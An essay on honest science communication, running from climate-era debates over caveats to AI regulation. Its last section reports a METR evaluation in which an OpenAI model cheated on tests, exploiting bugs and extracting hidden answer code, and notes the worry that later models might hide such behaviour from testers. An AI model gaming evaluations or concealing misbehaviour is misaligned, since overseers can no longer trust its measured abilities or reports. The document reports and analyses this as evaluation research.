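One test of doubters is whether their standard of proof rises as evidence arrives, and the academics do well on it. They had proposed deciding in advance which evidence would justify which policies, and when the evidence grew, the five who worked on the California report backed disclosure rules. Casado and his firm, a16z, have done less to show what would satisfy them. His 2024 article doesn't say how large a marginal risk would have to be. The firm's plan for federal legislation, described in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, still says that any new laws should be "evidence-based, clearly defining marginal risks", although it would also give agencies the resources to enforce existing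 law against people who misuse AI. People who called loss of control hypothetical in 2024 can now say whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face changes their minds, and if not, what would.

Casado's use of labels also recalls the earlier campaigns. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he told a Senate forum about "The Threat of AI Doomerism" and complained that people who predicted the end of humanity often had "minimal or no data". A podcast page from August 2025, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), advertises an explanation of how "doomerism" captured the debate. The complaint about data is fair, but "doomerism" groups researchers who have laboratory results with people who have only a feeling, as "alarmist" did for climate scientists.

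### What companies tell regulators

If companies want policy to follow the evidence, we might expect them to supply some when the government asks. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what they send. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. The team gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, then used language models to identify the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

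In comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more legal and government sources than their members did. The team suggests that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms relying on informal sources and associations making the legal case.

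Tran and colleagues didn't find that businesses cited their own work more than other commenters did. They had expected this pattern, which an earlier study had found in the food industry. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses and nine were universities.

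The team found little support in the comments for one version of the tobacco comparison, in which an industry overwhelms regulators with technical material that only it can produce. But they also write that the thin citations conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as "a potential delay tactic". The study can't establish that the calls are a delay tactic, because it didn't record which commenters had made them or what those commenters wanted the agency to do. The industry category covers businesses in general as well as the companies that build AI, and a "website" may be a blog post or a detailed technical report. The findings show that businesses, as a group, give regulators less documented evidence than their critics do.

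Companies also have stronger ways to influence policy than public comments. In 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It campaigns for a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Companies can have reasons other than delay for wanting national rules. Lofgren also thought the matter belonged to Congress, and a company has a fair complaint if it must follow dozens of different laws.

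The history of tobacco regulation is a reason to look closely at what such a framework contains. According to the California report, cigarette companies in the 1960s lobbied for a one-line warning on packets and fought stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill. Weak federal rules then overrode tougher state ones. A national AI law with disclosure duties as strong as California's would be hard to call a delay, but one that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would cut off the evidence that its supporters say they are waiting for.

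## What does honesty require of someone who wants to be heard?

An honest speaker can leave out many caveats, but must keep any whose omission would leave listeners believing something the evidence doesn't support. This standard is looser than the duty Schneider described, which was to state every doubt, but stricter than a ban on lying, because a speaker can mislead people with statements that are all true.

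### How much proof is enough

People disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

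Suppose that selling a poisonous batch of the drug would do 99 times as much harm as throwing away a good one. Selling is then worth the risk only if the maker is more than 99% sure that the batch is safe. If selling a faulty batch of buckles costs four times as much as scrapping a good one, the maker needs to be only 80% sure. A statistician can estimate how likely the batch is to be safe without considering the harm, but has to consider it to set the threshold.

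Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Its seriousness depends on the consequences of each error. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can avoid value judgements about those consequences by reporting a probability and letting other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability is also accepting a claim, namely that the probability is correct.

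Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, pointed out that judgement also enters much earlier. In her best-known example, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks causing needless regulation, and not counting them risks leaving people exposed to dioxin. Douglas also argued that values can help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. Someone who dreads floods may reasonably issue a warning on weaker evidence than a colleague would want, but the dread is no reason to think that the sea will rise faster.

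If this is right, nobody in the disputes over climate or AI is applying a neutral standard of proof. Schneider had made the same point in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*. Some people thought the evidence was already strong enough to act on, and others wanted to resolve more of the uncertainty first. He called both positions value judgements that science could not test.

Inductive risk also gives scientists a reason besides modesty to state their doubts. Two researchers may agree that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, but one may sound the alarm while the other says there is no good evidence of danger. An audience that hears only their conclusions will think they disagree about the facts. If the researchers also give the odds, people who weigh false alarms and missed disasters differently can apply their own threshold.

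### The case against openness

The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that insisting they do can be dangerous.

John's argument begins with how people learn from experts whose work they can't check. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out the two assumptions that John thinks people rely on. One is that scientific institutions work well enough that the claims they endorse meet scientific standards. The other is that claims which meet those standards deserve belief. A person can accept one assumption and reject the other. Someone may accept that astrologers follow the rules of astrology faithfully and still not believe a horoscope. People who deny climate change, on John's account,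 usually accept scientific standards but think that climate scientists aren't keeping to them.

Sincerity matters little on this view, because the public wants to know what the institution has established. An IPCC spokesperson who privately doubts an agreed finding should still present it. In a second paper, *Scientific deceit*, John (2018) imagines a climate scientist who sincerely believes, on evidence that other scientists have not yet reviewed, that warming is worse than feared. That scientist would be wrong to announce this when speaking as a scientist, even if it is probably true.

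John argues against transparency because most people have a mistaken idea of how good science works. They may think, for instance, that a good scientist never clings to a theory, although new theories often need stubborn defenders until someone can collect the evidence. Ordinary scientific behaviour will shock these people. In 2009 a large collection of climate scientists' emails became public. In one, a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline", and another discussed keeping rival papers out of an IPCC report. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, says that on closer inspection the emails contained nothing like fraud, but many readers thought they had found some. John says that publicising the inner workings of sausage factories "does not necessarily promote sausage sales", as quoted in *To better enable others to avoid being misled* (2018),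 on Andrew Gelman's blog.

John's argument against honesty goes furthest. In an example that Figdor recounts, a shepherd sees one wolf near the sheep, but knows that the townsfolk will come only for a pack. He shouts that there is a pack, and they save the flock. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading, because the false statement gives people a true belief, that the sheep are in danger. He accepts that honesty should be the default, but thinks that a falsely precise climate forecast could sometimes serve people better than an honest range, if they would take the range as a sign that scientists don't know.

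Schneider never went this far, and the argument assumes that scientists need false precision to be trusted. That looks doubtful, because in experiments people trusted a source almost as much when it gave a range as when it gave a single number.

### What John's critics say

Moore was reminded of a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors who had diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. He thinks John has found a real problem, since people who misunderstand a job will misjudge those who do it when they see it up close. But well-leading stops working once it is announced. If a weather service said publicly that it sometimes overstates storms for people's own good, they would start to discount its warnings. The method therefore requires some deception, and it works only on people who already trust the speaker, because suspicious people will be looking for that deception.

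Leaving out caveats in public is a common habit. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues argue freely among themselves about the effects of trade agreements but omit the caveats in public to avoid giving ammunition to "the barbarians".

Moore also argues that most people rely on others, such as journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups, to check scientists' work rather than checking it themselves. After the climate emails came out, eight separate investigations followed, including one by a committee of the British parliament. During the AIDS epidemic, ACT UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, while still wanting medical science to succeed. Moore thinks distrust can be useful because it leads people to set up such checks, which give experts a reason to behave well. These checks are impossible if experts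 keep their work secret.

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, thinks John takes the public's deference to science for granted. Scientific bodies now compete for belief with television channels, companies and social media, and a person may respect scientific standards but listen to someone else first. An institution in that position has to earn deference, and openness is one way to do it. She points out that *The New York Times*, which can no longer count on its authority, now explains to readers how its reporters verify what they report.

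Kelsall (2020), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, defends openness on a different basis, arguing that expert authorities hold positions of public trust, which carry strong duties to be open and honest. If secrecy turned out to work, Figdor's argument about competition would lose its force, but Kelsall's would not, because a trustee can't excuse a deception by showing that it worked.

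Byron Hyde, a philosopher at the universities of Bristol and Bangor, takes that possibility seriously. In *Lying increases trust in science* (2025), he starts from the paradox that transparency can reduce people's trust in science, even though they say they need it in order to trust. He argues that this happens because disclosing good news raises trust and disclosing bad news lowers it. An institution that cared only about being trusted would therefore make sure it always had good news to report, lying if necessary. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* gives the example of conflicts of interest. Some people wrongly believe that good scientists never have them, so a scientist might tell a "noble lie" to protect trust that is deserved.

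Hyde finds this conclusion troubling and doesn't recommend it. He blames the public's idealised picture of science and would correct it. In *There is a cost to being honest about science*, Hyde (2025) writes that if people saw scientists as human and fallible but still capable of good work, "we arguably wouldn't need to lie". Changing the public's view would take years, so it would be little help to someone who needs to give a warning now.

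Hyde's claim can be reconciled with the experiments, in which caveats made hardly any difference to trust on average, if readers don't regard a caveat as bad news. Most people already expect a forecast to be inexact, but they may not expect the forecaster to have been paid by a company with a stake in the result. An institution that lies to gain trust also deserves it less, and Moore and John agree that the aim is for people to trust those who deserve it.

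### Leaving out a caveat and leaving a false impression

John firmly forbids scientists from what he calls *wishful speaking*, a stricter limit than the titles of his papers suggest. A scientist speaks wishfully when the evidence doesn't establish a claim by the field's standards, but the scientist makes it anyway for the benefits of people believing it, whether or not it is true. An epidemiologist who declares a vaccine safe before the trials are complete, hoping to keep vaccination rates up, is speaking wishfully even if the result is good.

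John thinks a scientist who misleads the public with carefully chosen words does no less wrong than one who lies. Philosophers often treat misleading as less serious because the listener draws the false conclusion and so shares the blame, but John argues that the public is in no position to notice when a scientist is misleading them. In his example, an epidemiologist goes on the radio three mornings in a row. She says first that one study of a vaccine found no side effects, then that a second study found none, and then that there is no plausible way for the vaccine to cause them. Each statement is true, but she never mentions that animal studies did find side effects, and a sensible listener concludes that science has shown the vaccine to be safe.

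Silence can deceive in the same way when people expect a scientist to speak up if anything is wrong. A senior epidemiologist deceives people if she stays out of a public debate because her silence will reassure them. An unknown researcher can leave a dull result unpublished without deceiving anyone.

The shepherd doesn't seem to pass this test, because he claims something he knows to be false in order to save the sheep. Figdor objects that he treats the townsfolk's beliefs as tools, which is John's own reason for condemning wishful speaking. The townsfolk also end up with a false belief alongside the true one, and it could do harm. They might leave their own animals unguarded to fight a pack that isn't there, and fewer might come the next time he shouts.

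The arguments for saying less therefore permit different things. Inductive risk lets a scientist state a conclusion firmly once the evidence passes a reasonable threshold, without listing every remaining doubt. The case against sincerity lets a spokesperson leave out private doubts, and the case against transparency lets a laboratory keep its emails private. All three are omissions that can leave the audience with an accurate view of the evidence. Only well-leading and the noble lie allow a speaker to create a false impression, and both require the speaker to judge correctly what is good for the listeners and never to be found out.

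A speaker can apply the distinction by asking whether the missing caveat would change what a sensible listener concludes. A scientist on television in 1988 could honestly say that greenhouse gases were likely to warm the planet without explaining how the oceans take up heat. The same scientist could not honestly show a burnt cornfield and say "this is what global warming looks like" without adding that nobody could tell whether warming had anything to do with that summer's drought. Without that caveat, viewers would be left with a belief that the evidence didn't support.

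People who warn of catastrophic AI risk have less expert consensus to rely on than John's spokesperson. No body like the IPCC has agreed on a probability that AI will cause human extinction, so a researcher who gives one is offering a personal judgement rather than passing on an established finding. Listeners need that judgement to be sincere, as Nate Soares urges, and they need to know that it is personal.

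### Which principles can give way

Scientists who advise governments have to make such choices in writing. In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) proposed five principles for them to follow instead of improvising: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They held that some of these matter in themselves, while others are only means to an end, and scientists can trade those off against one another.

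Their main case was the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise, which left out faster ice flow. They judged that the incomplete figures could lead some readers to underestimate the danger. Michael Oppenheimer, the climate scientist of the three, had also worked with Brysse's team on the same case, so this isn't an independent judgement. The range suited readers who wanted numbers that the models could support, but it served a coastal engineer badly, because someone deciding how high to build a sea wall mostly needs to know how far the water might rise. Precision and relevance conflicted, and the IPCC favoured precision in the table and left relevance to the text.

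Schneider's account of the bind doesn't cover this kind of case, because it treats expressing doubts and warning effectively as opposing aims. Chris Russill, a communication scholar, credited Schneider with doing much to advance a precautionary view of climate change, but doubted that his framing of the problem could fully support it. One reason to share this doubt is that a precautionary argument relies on uncertainty to justify action. If the speaker treats each caveat as weakening the warning, the audience may learn to treat it as a reason to wait. Schneider himself wrote in the 1988 editorial that waiting for more data was also risky, because people would have to adapt to a larger change in the climate than if they cut some emissions at once. But he made this point while explaining a metaphor, and didn't include it in his definition of the bind.

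### Schneider's remedies

In his 1996 reply to Simon, Schneider complained that people who quoted his description of the bind left out his solutions. His two main solutions were for scientists to look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to produce newspaper pieces, longer articles and books, so that anyone who heard the short version could find out what it left out.

He also wanted scientists to separate three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what to do about it. The first two are scientific, but the third depends on values, and he thought scientists should tell their audiences so. When they give a probability, they should explain what it rests on and whether it is objective or subjective. For example, a researcher might say "more than 10%, and that is my own judgement, because nobody can calculate it."

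Of the three questions, speakers most often skip the second, and the audience then supplies its own answer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a survey from October 2005, when public health officials feared that the H5N1 bird flu virus would begin to spread easily between people. Most public health experts put the chance of this within three years at around 10%. Technology experts, who were preparing to discuss how society would cope, gave higher figures. They had probably seen how worried the health experts were and assumed the odds were high. But even a low chance was enough to worry the health experts, because the survey also produced an estimate that the virus would kill about 15% of the people it infected.

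Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from one in five to four in five. Experts sometimes avoid numbers because they fear sounding more exact than they are, but this leaves readers, who know less, to guess the number themselves.

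### The loaded dice

Schneider's favourite metaphor was a set of "climatic dice" with 120 faces. Each face stands for a kind of season a region can have, such as warm, cold, wet or dry, and a long weather record shows how often each kind turns up. The greenhouse effect replaces some of the cold faces with warm ones. It would also replace wet faces with dry ones in the middle of the continents, if some climate models were right.

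To illustrate the metaphor with invented numbers, suppose the die starts with 40 faces for hot summers, 40 for ordinary ones and 40 for cold ones, and warming turns 20 of the cold faces into hot ones. The chance of a hot summer rises from a third to a half, and the chance of a cold one falls from a third to a sixth.

Suppose someone thinks the die is equally likely to be fair or loaded in this way, and then a hot summer comes. A hot summer is one and a half times as likely with the loaded die, so this person should now be 60% sure that the die is loaded, up from 50%. On these numbers, nobody should have learned much more than that from the heat of 1988. A cold summer would have lowered the figure to 33%, which is far from a refutation. Because a loaded die can still land on a cold face, a speaker who had used the metaphor in 1988 would have had an answer ready for the cool summer that Schneider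 feared.

Even after 30 summers that match the loaded die's odds exactly, with 15 hot, ten ordinary and five cold, the observer who started out 50% sure that the die was loaded will be only about 93% sure. By then 30 years of extra carbon dioxide will have gone into the air. Schneider thought the dice made it clear that nobody can tell from one roll whether a die is loaded, and that waiting for more rolls does harm.

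The loaded dice metaphor is hard to cut in a way that misleads. If an editor keeps only "we are loading the climatic dice", the quote still conveys both urgency and chance, because readers know that dice are unpredictable. With "scary scenarios", an editor can remove the odds and leave only the frightening part.

The dice metaphor still leaves out how many faces have changed, which is what scientists were arguing about. It also depends on people knowing the original faces from a long and reliable record. That was a reasonable assumption for summer temperatures, but nobody has such a record for advanced AI, so a speaker who used the dice to talk about human extinction would falsely imply that the odds are known.

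### One test result in three versions

AI researchers have measurements of what their systems can do, and one published in June 2026 is a good case for practicing Schneider's remedies. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine a new model called GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works without stopping.

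Sol cheated. METR (2026) found that it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model that the group had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it dug out hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result then depended on how the testers scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
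|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Throwing the attempts out left the team with no data for several of the longest tasks, and an interval from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The team still believed, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

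An over-hedged version, as an illustration, might run:

> "On one suite of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when detected cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when cheating attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success. None of these figures is a robust measurement. The suite is unreliable at the upper end, and prompts and the wording of instructions may affect how often the model cheats."

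Every word is accurate, and a specialist would appreciate it. But it takes more than half a minute to read aloud, and most listeners wouldn't know whether the news was good or bad. It also includes many caveats but leaves out the team's conclusion, which non-specialists need most.

A stripped version, also an illustration, is much easier to remember:

> "OpenAI's new AI can do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks."

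The number comes from the 270 hours in METR's post, which is almost seven working weeks. But it holds only if cheating counts as success, and even then only half the time. The listener ends up believing something the testers explicitly declined to support. A speaker with the opposite aim could reduce the same post to "OpenAI's new AI is no better than one from last winter", because the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Leaving out the caveats would then make the danger look smaller, as it did with sea level in 2007.

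A balanced version, again an illustration, fits into Schneider's twenty seconds:

> "OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often on a test of software skills that outside testers couldn't get a reliable score. Their estimates ran from 11 hours of human work to over 270. Going by other evidence, some of it from OpenAI, they doubt it is far ahead of its best rivals."

This leaves out the middle estimate, the confidence intervals and the 50% success rate. The estimate and intervals would change few listeners' conclusions. But without the success rate, listeners may think the model can reliably do "11 hours of human work", so a speaker with five more seconds should use them to mention it. The words "some of it from OpenAI" stay in because listeners would otherwise assume that the reassuring part came entirely from outsiders.

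The balanced version also omits that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. The testers say that the company reviewed it for confidential information and that they changed none of their conclusions, but they warn readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. That caveat could go in a newspaper article, the next step up in Schneider's series. The article could also explain that the team found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. They would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since it might have learned to hide what it was doing. This is surprising enough that a speaker who tried to explain it in one sentence would probably confuse people.

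Journalists also found good short forms. Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, makes the main doubt the news in nine words. The writer of the article imagines someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots, and who would therefore question the scale. That 23-fold difference is close to the real gap between the lowest and highest estimates, and anyone who repeats the comparison also repeats the doubt. Its weakness is that a bathroom scale doesn't go wrong because the person standing on it is trying to fool it. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, goes on to say that it cheats "more than any model before it". METR had compared Sol only with public models it had tested in one particular setup, but leaving out that caveat is fairly harmless.

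None of the three illustrations includes a recommendation, and METR's figures can't settle what anyone should do. A campaigner might add, "I think companies shouldn't release models that nobody can measure." Someone else could accept every number and reply that the model seems no more capable than others already on sale. Schneider's rule allows the campaigner to state this opinion as forcefully as they like, as long as the audience can distinguish it from the test result.

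Speakers are bad judges of what their audience has understood. Issues in Science and Technology recommends a simple check: trying the message on a few people who resemble the intended audience and asking them to restate it in their own words. If they say that Sol can run unattended for 270 hours, the wording has misled them, even though the speaker never made that claim.
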